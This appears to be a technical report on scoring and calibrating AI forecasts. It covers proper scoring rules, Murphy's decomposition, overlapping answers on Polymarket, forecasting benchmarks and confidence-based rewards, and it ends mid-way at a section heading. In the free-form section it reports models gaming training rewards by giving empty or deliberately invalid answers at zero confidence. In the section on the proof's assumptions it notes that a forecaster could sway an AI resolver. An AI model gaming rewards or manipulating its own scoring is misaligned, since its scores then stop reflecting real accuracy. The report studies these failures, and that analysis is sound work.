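# Calibrated AI forecasts when answers overlap or outcomes are unclear

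## What does a scoring rule assume about the question?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. A single forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, whether or not the event happens. Comparing forecasters, or training a model to forecast better, therefore requires a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a number. Under the better scoring rules, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports exactly the probability it believes.

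That guarantee is a theorem whose premises mostly concern the question rather than the forecaster. Real questions sometimes violate them. Two of the listed answers may both turn out to be true, the organisers may cancel the question, or people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. One yes-or-no question asks whether the National Hurricane Center's summary of the 2025 North Atlantic season will list at least 15 named storms at 23:59 UTC on 30 November. If a forecaster answers 0.7 in October, that number is the forecast. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes and which source to use. Here they specify a summary, a threshold and a minute.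 The resolver is whoever applies the criteria, which can be a person, a committee or a vote. In this case it was three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a fourth agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for the questions on which the three disagreed. Resolution is the act of recording the answer, and the verdict is the answer recorded. The verdict usually matches the event, but it can be wrong if, for example, an agent misreads the summary.

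### Two scores, and why honesty pays

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If p is the forecast probability of yes, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (p − y)². Lower is better, and a fully confident forecast scores 0 if it comes true and 1 if it fails. Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, and some software averages over the answers instead. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, notes that the sum and the average differ by a factor equal to the number of answers, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which form was used.

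The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 0. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 0 scores minus infinity.

Why should a forecaster be honest under the Brier score? Let q be what it believes and p what it reports. By its own lights, the score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is

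q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p. All the forecaster controls is (p − q)², which is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else. The honest report is therefore the best one, and no other report ties with it, which is what makes the rule strictly proper. (A rule that is merely proper allows ties.)

The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The curve bends downwards throughout, so this point is the maximum.

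A small misreport worsens the expected score only slightly. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.22 from reporting 0.6, and 0.30 from reporting 1. If the true chance is 0.7 on every question, the honest forecaster needs about 340 independent questions for their expected lead over a rival who always reports 0.6 to reach twice its standard error. Bosse and colleagues cite this need for large samples as a reason to generate questions by machine.

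A scoring rule can easily be improper even if it looks sensible. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it believes an event has a probability of 0.7, it expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against this linear score, which rewards exaggeration.

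There is a general recipe for avoiding the trap. Count higher scores as better, so that the Brier score takes a minus sign. With the exception of some pathological cases, a rule for yes-or-no questions is strictly proper exactly when some strictly convex function G, a curve that bends upwards everywhere, generates it as follows:

score if yes = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

score if no = G(p) − pG′(p)

G′ is the slope of G. Weighting the scores for the two outcomes by q and 1 − q gives a report p an expected score of G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score, G(q), only by reporting p = q. The Brier score comes from G(p) = p² − p, and the log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

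The converse is less obvious, and Frongillo and Kash (2012) explain it in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the forecaster's belief. The best expected score at each belief is therefore the maximum of a set of linear functions, which is always convex.

Both scores extend to longer lists of answers. The forecast becomes a set of probabilities that sum to 1. The Brier score becomes the sum of the squared differences over all the answers, while the log score still depends only on the probability given to the answer that occurred. The proof for the Brier score is almost the same, since the expected score is Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)² plus a term the forecaster cannot affect.

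Under any strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but different rules penalize the same error differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly tied at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus, a forecasting website, says it prefers the log score for this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%, because it wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

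### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, and it is a weaker requirement than it sounds.

Take ten days with rain on three of them. A forecaster says 0.6 on four of the days, and it rains on three of those. On the other six days it says 0.1, and all six stay dry. Its average Brier score is 0.09. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

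Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often it then rained, so lower is better. The forecaster said 0.6 on 40% of days, when the frequency of rain was 0.75, and 0.1 on the other 60%, when it was 0. The term is therefore 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.015. Refinement is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate of 0.3, which is 0.4 × 0.45² + 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.135. A higher value is better because it means the forecaster separated wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. Calibration minus refinement plus uncertainty is 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09, which equals the Brier score. Meteorologists often call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", but this report uses "refinement" because "resolution"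 also means recording a question's answer.

A second forecaster says 0.3 every day. This matches the observed frequency exactly, so its calibration term is zero. Its refinement is also zero, and it scores 0.21, more than twice as bad as the miscalibrated forecaster. Brier used the same case in 1950, and his version of the score, which is twice as large, gives 0.42. Forecasting the base rate every day gives perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella.

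Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a clearer derivation of the split. It replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated, so 0.6 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0. The corrected forecasts score 0.075. The calibration term is the original forecasts' score minus the corrected score (0.09 − 0.075), and refinement is the score from always forecasting the base rate minus the corrected score (0.21 − 0.075). The argument does not depend on the Brier score, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that every proper score splits the same way.

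The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration, but that relabelling the forecasts cannot improve refinement, which takes more information. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, add that every proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest belief, but that not every rule makes it worth the effort to find out more. Under the Brier score, the expected reward for information is the average squared distance by which it moves the belief. If information moves the belief from 0.3 to 0.75 on four days in ten, and to 0 on the rest, the expected reward is 0.135, which equals the refinement term.

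The same split works for language models. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, about 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored about 0.207. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated (0.015 against 0.018) but scored worse overall because its refinement was lower (0.067 against 0.076). Differences this small call for some caution, because the researchers sorted forecasts into ten bins before computing the terms, and Siegert notes that with binned forecasts the three parts need not add up exactly to the original score.

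### The assumptions inside the proof

Every frequency in that calculation is a frequency of verdicts, and every outcome that enters a score is a verdict. The proof that a scoring rule is proper doesn't address this. It starts from the expected score, q times the score for yes plus 1 − q times the score for no, which already depends on four assumptions about the question.

The expression has one term per answer, with weights that sum to 1, so exactly one listed answer must be true. Brier required classes that are "mutually exclusive and exhaustive", and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says its log score is for questions where one of a set of outcomes can happen. Overlapping answers violate this requirement. For example, if a question lists five companies and asks which will release a new model in March, three of the answers may be true.

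Each term also ends in a score, so the resolver must record the true answer. This assumption fails when a question is annulled, which means no forecast on it counts, or partially resolved, which means the recorded answer is something between yes and no. The cause can lie outside the question. In the sample that a human expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, one question lost its source when a US government shutdown halted data collection.

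The resolver must also record the answer correctly. The weight q is the forecaster's belief about the event, but the score depends on the recorded verdict. With outcome noise, the verdict doesn't match what happened, because a true yes is recorded as no or the reverse.

Finally, a scoring rule assumes that q stays fixed while p varies, so the forecast must not affect the record. This assumption fails if the forecaster can influence the resolver, for example when an AI resolver reads an argument that the forecaster published to support its own number. Human resolvers can be influenced too. Metaculus's competition rules leave the final resolution of every question to the company's sole discretion. This is a sensible way to end disputes, but it also means that anyone trying to influence a resolution would put pressure on the company.

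All four presume that there is a true answer for the resolver to find. When the criteria depend on judgement, there may not be one. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in a named report on political freedom. The replacement is clear, but it is a different question. The essay *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its letter departs from its spirit in this way, but says that a close proxy can be good enough. Precise wording can also cause problems. One participant in the online discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for a Metaculus question to resolve on a technicality, against a fairly clear common-sense answer. Whether such a resolution is an error depends on whether the true answer is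 determined by the question's wording or by what its writer meant, and the mathematics of scoring rules does not settle that.

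## What happens to the score when several listed answers can be true?

On the last day of 2024, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi played in New York for the world title in blitz, a fast form of chess. With the final still undecided after seven games, Carlsen suggested sharing the title. Chess.com's report, *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*, says no individual world chess championship had been shared before. Officials of FIDE, the international chess federation, agreed and changed the rules on the spot, according to the Internet Chess Club (2024).

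People had bet on the 2024 World Blitz Championship at Polymarket, a prediction market where a share in an answer pays $1 if the answer is marked true. The question had a separate yes-or-no answer for each of several named players, and a catch-all for anyone else. Struct's *Will Hans Niemann win the 2024 World Blitz Championship*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket trades, gives the rule for Niemann's answer, which resolves yes if he wins and no otherwise. The catch-all, which drew about $6 million in trading, would resolve yes if somebody outside the named group won. Its rules, copied in Struct's *Will another person win the 2024 World Blitz Championship*, cover eliminations and a cancelled tournament but don't mention two winners.

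Polymarket's design allows exactly one answer in such a list to be true. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) cite the championship as a case where this design could not represent what happened. FIDE's *World Blitz Championship* confirms that the two men shared one title, the Open, although the paper describes them as winners of different sections. The last buyers of yes on the catch-all answer paid 99.9 cents, so they evidently expected Polymarket to pick it.

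This tie hardly affected anyone's best forecast, because nobody expected it. A forecaster who gave a shared title one chance in a thousand would have had probabilities summing to 1.001. The effect is larger when the overlap is foreseeable. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, a 2026 law firm note, gives the example of a market on which of two actors will make a cameo in a film, when both might. For a question such as which individuals President Trump will officially meet in 2025, honest probabilities could easily sum to 10 or more.

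### The best forecast when the probabilities must sum to 1

Suppose a question asks which of three companies will release a new model in March. A forecaster gives company A a 0.9 chance, B 0.6 and C 0.1. These are marginal probabilities, meaning each is the chance that one answer is true, whether or not the others are. They sum to 1.6, which is the number of companies the forecaster expects to release a model. These probabilities are coherent, but the forecaster cannot report them if the organiser accepts only forecasts that sum to 1.

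Take the Brier score first. If m is the belief about an answer and p the report, the expected score is

Σ(pₖ − mₖ)² + Σmₖ(1 − mₖ).

This is the algebra for a single yes-or-no question, repeated for each answer. The second sum is 0.42 whatever the forecaster reports. The first is the squared distance between the report and the belief, so the best report is the permitted forecast closest to the belief. Squared distance penalises one large gap more than several small ones, so the forecaster should spread the excess of 0.6 evenly. Taking 0.2 from each answer gives 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. A probability can't be negative, so C stops at 0 and A and B lose 0.25 each, which makes the best report 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

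The log score is defined for questions with one true answer, so it must be extended to questions with several. The obvious extension adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to every answer that came true. Its expected value is Σmₖ ln pₖ, where mₖ is the forecaster's belief that answer k is true and pₖ is the probability reported for it. Moving a little probability to an answer raises this sum at the rate mₖ/pₖ, so the best report makes mₖ/pₖ equal for all three answers. The forecaster therefore divides each belief by 1.6, the sum of the beliefs, and reports 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.0625.

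The forecast that is best under the Brier score assigns C a probability of zero, so it has a one-in-ten chance of scoring minus infinity under the summed log score. The log-optimal report does only slightly worse than the best forecast under the Brier score, with an expected score of 0.586 against 0.555.

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper on an exclusive list, where the forecaster's beliefs sum to 1 and can be reported as they are. When several answers can be true, the beliefs may sum to more than 1, so the forecaster has to report something else. The best alternative differs between the two scores because they penalise errors differently. The Brier score measures errors as differences, so the best report lowers each belief by the same amount until one reaches zero. The log score depends on ratios, so the best report lowers each belief by the same proportion.

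A reader can't recover the forecaster's beliefs from either substitute. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would also report 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Under the log score, the report preserves the ratios between the probabilities but not their size. Beliefs of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05 lead to the same report as beliefs twice as high. Calibration also suffers. If the forecaster is right about the chances and reports whatever gives the best expected Brier score, the events to which it assigns 65% will happen 90% of the time, and it will look badly underconfident because it followed its incentives.

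The probabilities of the listed answers can also add up to less than 1. If the beliefs are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there is a good chance that no company releases anything. When the report must still total 1, the Brier score rewards adding the same amount to each answer, which gives about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. The log score rewards multiplying each answer by the same factor, which gives about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

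All of this assumes that the resolver records every true answer, but Polymarket's resolver has to choose one. Because only one answer is recorded, the Brier and log scores again have the same best report, which is now the probability that the resolver will choose each answer. That probability depends on which releases happen together and how the resolver tends to choose between them. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to only A releasing, 0.1 to only B, 0.5 to A and B, and 0.1 to A and C. The marginals are the same as before, and the table shows how much the best report changes.

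| Company | Chance of a release | Best report, Brier | Best report, summed log | Resolver picks a true answer at random | Resolver picks the first true answer listed | Resolver picks the last true answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5625 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The best report for A can range from 0.30 to 0.90 even if the forecaster's beliefs about the companies stay the same. A forecaster who knows the resolver's habits would score better than one who knows only about the companies.

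### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to score each answer as a separate yes-or-no question. The forecaster enters 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which is its best report under either rule. For the Brier score, the organiser only has to drop the requirement that the forecast sum to 1. For the log score, the organiser must also add ln(1 − p) for each false answer. Without that term, the summed score penalises low probabilities on true answers but not high probabilities on false ones, so a forecaster whose probabilities no longer had to sum to 1 would report 1 for every answer.

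Separate yes-or-no scores don't measure how well a forecast captures the relationship between answers. Suppose company A has a 0.8 probability of releasing a model and company B has a 0.6 probability. The probability that both release one can't exceed 0.6, because B must be one of them. It also can't be below 0.4, because the probability of at least one release, which is 0.8 + 0.6 minus the probability of both, would then exceed 1. Any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is possible, and if the releases are independent, it is 0.48. At 0.4, at least one company is certain to release a model, while at 0.6, there is a 0.2 probability that neither will. That difference matters a great deal to someone whose plans fail only if neither company releases a model.

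An organiser who wants to know how likely the answers are to be true together can list every combination: both, only A, only B, or neither. Exactly one combination must occur, so all the guarantees for exclusive lists apply again, and anyone can get the probability of A by adding the probabilities of the combinations that contain it. But the list doubles with each added answer. Three answers make 8 combinations, 10 make 1,024, and 20 make more than a million. Nobody has a carefully formed belief about each of a million combinations, and most would receive a probability too small to check.

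The third option is to rewrite the list so that its answers no longer overlap. "Which company will release a model first?" has one answer unless there is a tie, and "How many of the three will release one?" always has one. Both are easy to forecast and score, but neither is the organiser's original question. Rewriting also requires organisers to foresee how answers might overlap. The chess question had a catch-all for unexpected players and a rule for cancellation, but it didn't cover a shared title because no one had shared the title before. A general tie-break would have helped, such as counting the alphabetically first name as the winner, but traders' forecasts would then have depended partly on alphabetical order. Organisers can instead divide the payout between tied answers, which raises the issues of partial resolution covered in a later section.

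For most overlapping lists, separate yes-or-no questions seem the best default, because the forecaster gives only one probability per answer and nobody has to anticipate ties. Forecasting combinations of answers makes sense when there are two or three answers and a decision depends on which of them are true together.

### How two benchmarks score their lists

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on forecasting questions from the prediction market Kalshi, treats each listed answer as a separate yes-or-no question. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) calls the overall question an event and each listed answer a market. Markets in one event can overlap, for example in a question about which people Trump will meet. A model gives each market its own probability, and these probabilities can sum to more than 1 across the event. The Brier score for an event is the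 average squared error over its markets, and the benchmark score is the average over events.

Each market therefore has a weight of one divided by the number of markets in its event. Without that weight, long lists would dominate the score, since the 1,367 events contain 72,136 markets, or about 53 each. Even with it, skill on short lists improves the score far more than skill on long ones. In an event with 50 exclusive markets, a forecaster with no knowledge gives each one 0.02 and scores 0.0196, while a forecaster who knows the winner scores 0. In an event with two exclusive markets, the forecaster with no knowledge scores 0.25, so knowing the winner improves the score by nearly 13 times as much. Yang and colleagues' reference point of 0.25 for random guessing is therefore much too lenient for long exclusive lists.

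The formula for calibration error has no such weight. It counts each market once, so events with many markets dominate it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the market prices had nearly the same Brier score (0.184 and 0.187, each with a margin of 0.006), but GPT-5 had the lower calibration error (0.042 against 0.069). The two measures cover the same events but in effect weight them differently.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use only yes-or-no questions and lists whose answers they treat as mutually exclusive. Their benchmark replays 1,568 past Polymarket events, and 190 of the 230 used for evaluation are lists. They prompt the model to give probabilities that sum to 1. If the probabilities do not, the scoring code sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by their total. It would change a forecast of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.5625, 0.375 and 0.0625.

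This step corrects careless arithmetic when the listed answers are truly exclusive, but when they overlap, it would change an honest forecast without flagging the change. The result would also be odd, because proportional scaling gives the best report for the summed log score, while Forecast-Dojo uses the Brier score. The selection offers limited protection, since a list can be exclusive by Polymarket's rules and still have two true answers in the world. The chess question is an example, though it predates the period the benchmark covers.

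The code also requires labels to match exactly. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the right answer in a list of two but spells it differently from the list, and gives 0.3 to the other. The code then gives the right answer a probability of 0 and treats the misspelled one as a separate, false answer with a probability of 0.7. The Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, becomes 1 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 1.58 instead of 0.18. That is far worse than the 0.50 the model would get for an unreadable output, which the code replaces with an even split.

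How often this happens is unclear, but the treatment of labels affects the findings. With exact labels, Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between how much a model improved over the life of an event and how much new evidence it recorded. The correlation fell to 0.60 after they corrected for typography. A later section covers the harder problem of free-form answers, which have no fixed list of labels.

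### Deadlines inside deadlines

Some answers overlap by definition. A trade deal signed "by June" is also signed "by December". Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a collection of past rulings, notes that Polymarket often asks the same question with several deadlines, and that a yes on the earlier one should carry over to the later one if the criteria are otherwise identical. In a coherent forecast, the probability therefore never falls as the deadline gets later.

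Honest forecasting remains the best strategy when each deadline is scored as a separate question, because a sum of proper scores is also proper. But this method counts one misjudgement several times. Suppose a forecaster gives a deal a 0.7 chance by June, 0.8 by September and 0.9 by December, and the talks collapse. The forecaster's Brier scores are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81, for a total penalty of 1.94. Another forecaster who also gave 0.9 for December, but answered only that question, is penalised 0.81. Averaging over the deadlines, as Prophet Arena does within an event, removes most of the extra penalty, provided the benchmark groups the deadlines as one event.

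Averaging does not create more evidence. In the previous section, we found that an honest forecaster needs about 340 independent questions to establish a modest lead. Five deadlines on each of 68 deals also make 340 questions, but if every deal succeeds or fails as a whole, they carry little more information than 68 independent questions. An analyst who treats all 340 as independent will report margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

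Resolution errors spread the same way. Polymarket had a question on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, and the dispute was over what counts as a suit. According to the Polymarket Guide, the voters who settled it accepted a technical definition and then applied it to versions of the question with other deadlines. If that definition was wrong, the same error affected every version.

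An organiser can remove the overlap by asking about separate intervals: by June, July to September, October to December, or not this year. But keeping the overlap is sometimes useful because it can give near misses a better score. For example, one forecaster is certain of a deal between July and September, and another is certain of a deal by June. If the parties sign in October, both get the worst possible Brier score of 2 on the intervals. On the nested deadlines of June, September and December, the first forecaster gets one deadline wrong and scores 1, while the second gets two wrong and scores 2. Meteorologists use nested thresholds for this reason in the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors at each threshold.

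### Consistency checks and false alarms

Logical links between answers also let researchers test a forecaster before anyone knows the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If the model used those probabilities as prices for buying bets that pay $1, a trader could sell it one bet on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one bet would pay out, so the trader would make at least $0.20 whoever won. Such a guaranteed profit is called arbitrage.

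Paleka and colleagues turn this into a measure. They imagine a trader who can move the model's probability for each question from F to some new value p. The trader gains ln p − ln F if the answer is yes and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F) if it is no. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee across every combination of outcomes that logic permits. For two questions that are exact opposites, with forecasts a and b, it works out as

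−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for a failed check. If the two parties are treated as opposites, a forecast of 0.6 for each gives a score of 0.04.

The measured inconsistency depends on which outcomes "logic permits." If a checker treats releases by companies A and B as opposites when both can happen, honest forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 produce an inconsistency of 0.34, more than 30 times the threshold. The trader's profit is not guaranteed, because the trader loses if both companies release a model. Paleka and colleagues use a second language model to reject sets of questions that do not fit the intended logic, such as two questions meant to be opposites whose criteria are not. This should catch overlaps visible in the wording, but it would have missed the one in the chess final, where the rules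 for each player looked mutually exclusive to everyone.

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that real traders used the same logic to make about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Buying a share in every answer for less than $1 in total is safe there because Polymarket pays out on exactly one answer, even if two players share a title. The prices have to sum to $1 because they concern which answer Polymarket will pay out on, so they would be a poor guide to how many players could win.

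Passing the checks is limited evidence that a forecaster is accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything, for example, passes the check on opposites perfectly. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the overall inconsistency measures correlated with Brier scores at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions, partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, it did better on that check, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

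### Splitting a category changes the forecast

Rewriting the list can change what people believe as well as how they report it, whereas every repair so far assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are fixed. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

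In Tversky and Koehler's explanation, support theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, and its stated probability is that support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together get more support than the whole.

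Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect in 2005, in which people given a list of categories start from an even split and adjust too little. For example, a forecaster might believe that X has a 0.2 chance and Y 0.8, but move only halfway from the even split to those beliefs. Offered X and Y, it reports 0.35 for X. If the organiser breaks Y into four equally likely parts, the even split gives each category 0.2 and the report for X falls to 0.20, even though nothing about X has changed.

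Forecasters' pull toward an even split complicates the choice between repairs, because turning a list of ten answers into ten yes-or-no questions changes that split from 0.1 to 0.5. If the answers are exclusive and equally likely, a forecaster who reports the midpoint between the true probability and the even split now gives 0.3 for each answer, and the probabilities sum to 3. A proper score will rightly penalise that. But two forecasters who answered differently worded versions of the question are no longer comparable, and a model that looks calibrated on one version may not be on the other.

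It is less certain whether language models share this habit. One of the checks by Paleka and colleagues comes close to testing it. The check splits the question "P or Q" into two parts that cannot both be true, "P" and "Q but not P", whose probabilities should add up to that of the whole. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 60% of the sets built from forecasting sites and 63% of those built from news articles. But the model failed 56% and 53% of the time when the researchers only paraphrased a question, so splitting may add little to the instability that any change of wording causes. The failure rates also don't show whether the parts came out too high, as support theory predicts, or too low.

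Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena handled exclusive and nested markets correctly, a more favorable result than Paleka and colleagues reported. The difference may come partly from newer models and partly from the procedure, since Paleka and colleagues put each question to the model separately, without showing it the related questions its answers had to be consistent with. A cleaner test would give a model two versions of the same exclusive question, one with a category whole and one with that category split, repeat each version many times, and compare the gap between the versions with the variation between paraphrases.

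## How should free-form answers be scored when they differ in wording or precision?

Forecast-Dojo can compare labels by spelling because Polymarket supplies a list of answers. Many questions have no such list. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on questions generated from news articles. One question was who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a single answer and its probability q that the answer is right. A second language model, the answer matcher, checks whether that answer means the same as the recorded one, Yulia Svyrydenko. It should accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" where the recorded answer is "Geoffrey Hinton".

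### The reward for an answer and its probability

Chandak and colleagues score each attempt as follows:

1 − (q − 1)² if the matcher accepts the answer

−q² if it does not

They call this a Brier score, but it runs from −1 to 1 and higher is better. A model that states a confidence of 0 scores 0 whatever it answers. In one of their examples, the question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a confidence of 0.85 and scored −0.72. Partway through training, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.6 and scored −0.36. Later still, it was wrong again, with a confidence of 0.3, and scored −0.09.

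Let p be the chance that the matcher accepts the answer. The expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

This peaks at q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by reporting its honest confidence, whichever answer it gives. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer that the matcher is most likely to accept.

Chandak and colleagues derive the formula from the Brier score for long lists by assuming that the forecaster gives zero probability to every unstated answer. They concede in a footnote that this is technically incorrect, because a forecaster who is 40% sure of one name usually has others in mind. The algebra above works without this assumption, as long as the matcher either accepts or rejects the answer.

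Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used the same reward in another form, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The reward needs the point for correctness because, with the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without that point, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy fell to zero.

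Their theorem covers a whole family of rewards. The model earns λ points for a correct answer and pays a penalty S(q, 1) if it is right or S(q, 0) if it is wrong. If the penalty is a proper scoring rule, honest confidence is optimal, because the λ points do not depend on q. For the likeliest answer to be optimal too, the penalty must also satisfy

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

To see why, suppose an honest model's chance of being right rises slightly. Its expected reward for correctness rises by λ times the increase. The penalty for a right answer, S(p, 1), applies a little more often, and the penalty for a wrong one, S(p, 0), a little less often. The model's stated confidence also changes, but near the honest report a small change in confidence barely changes the expected penalty. The total expected reward therefore rises at the rate λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)], which the condition keeps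 from going negative.

For the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough. For the log penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough. The theorem therefore requires a bounded score. With λ = 1 and the log penalty, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores lower on average than a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0.

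Damani and colleagues built a small game to check this. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown frequencies, then guessed the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the Brier penalty guessed right 34% of the time. A model trained with the log penalty gave the invalid answer on nearly every round, so it had no correct guesses and a calibration error of zero. This did not happen on HotpotQA, whose trivia questions require combining several passages. The log-trained model reached 59.5% accuracy there, against 62.1% for the Brier-trained model.

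The Brier version also compares well with training on correctness alone, which reached 63.0% on HotpotQA. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested the same reward on mathematics and found a larger loss of accuracy, from 56.9% to 54.8% with one 7-billion-parameter model and from 59.5% to 52.1% with an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. The theorem does not rule this out, because it describes the best policy under the reward, which training may not find.

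### Several answers at once

Asking for one answer discards the probabilities the model assigns to other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the same research group's reward to sets of answers. The model gives K different answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the K confidences. If the model states the probability p it assigns to an answer, that answer adds p − p(1 − p)/K to its expected reward. This amount rises with p, so the model does best by listing the K answers it considers most likely to count as correct.

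If a question has only one correct answer, Puri and colleagues require the model's confidences in its answers to sum to at most 1. Otherwise they drop that limit, in effect asking a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, the trained model listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in each set of three. A model trained to give single answers averaged 0.65 when the researchers sampled it three times. However, the multi-answer model's first choice was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%.

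The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. The model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Its first answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Any format that asks for a set of probabilities may lead to this mistake, because the listed answers look like the only possible ones.

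### When a vaguer answer pays

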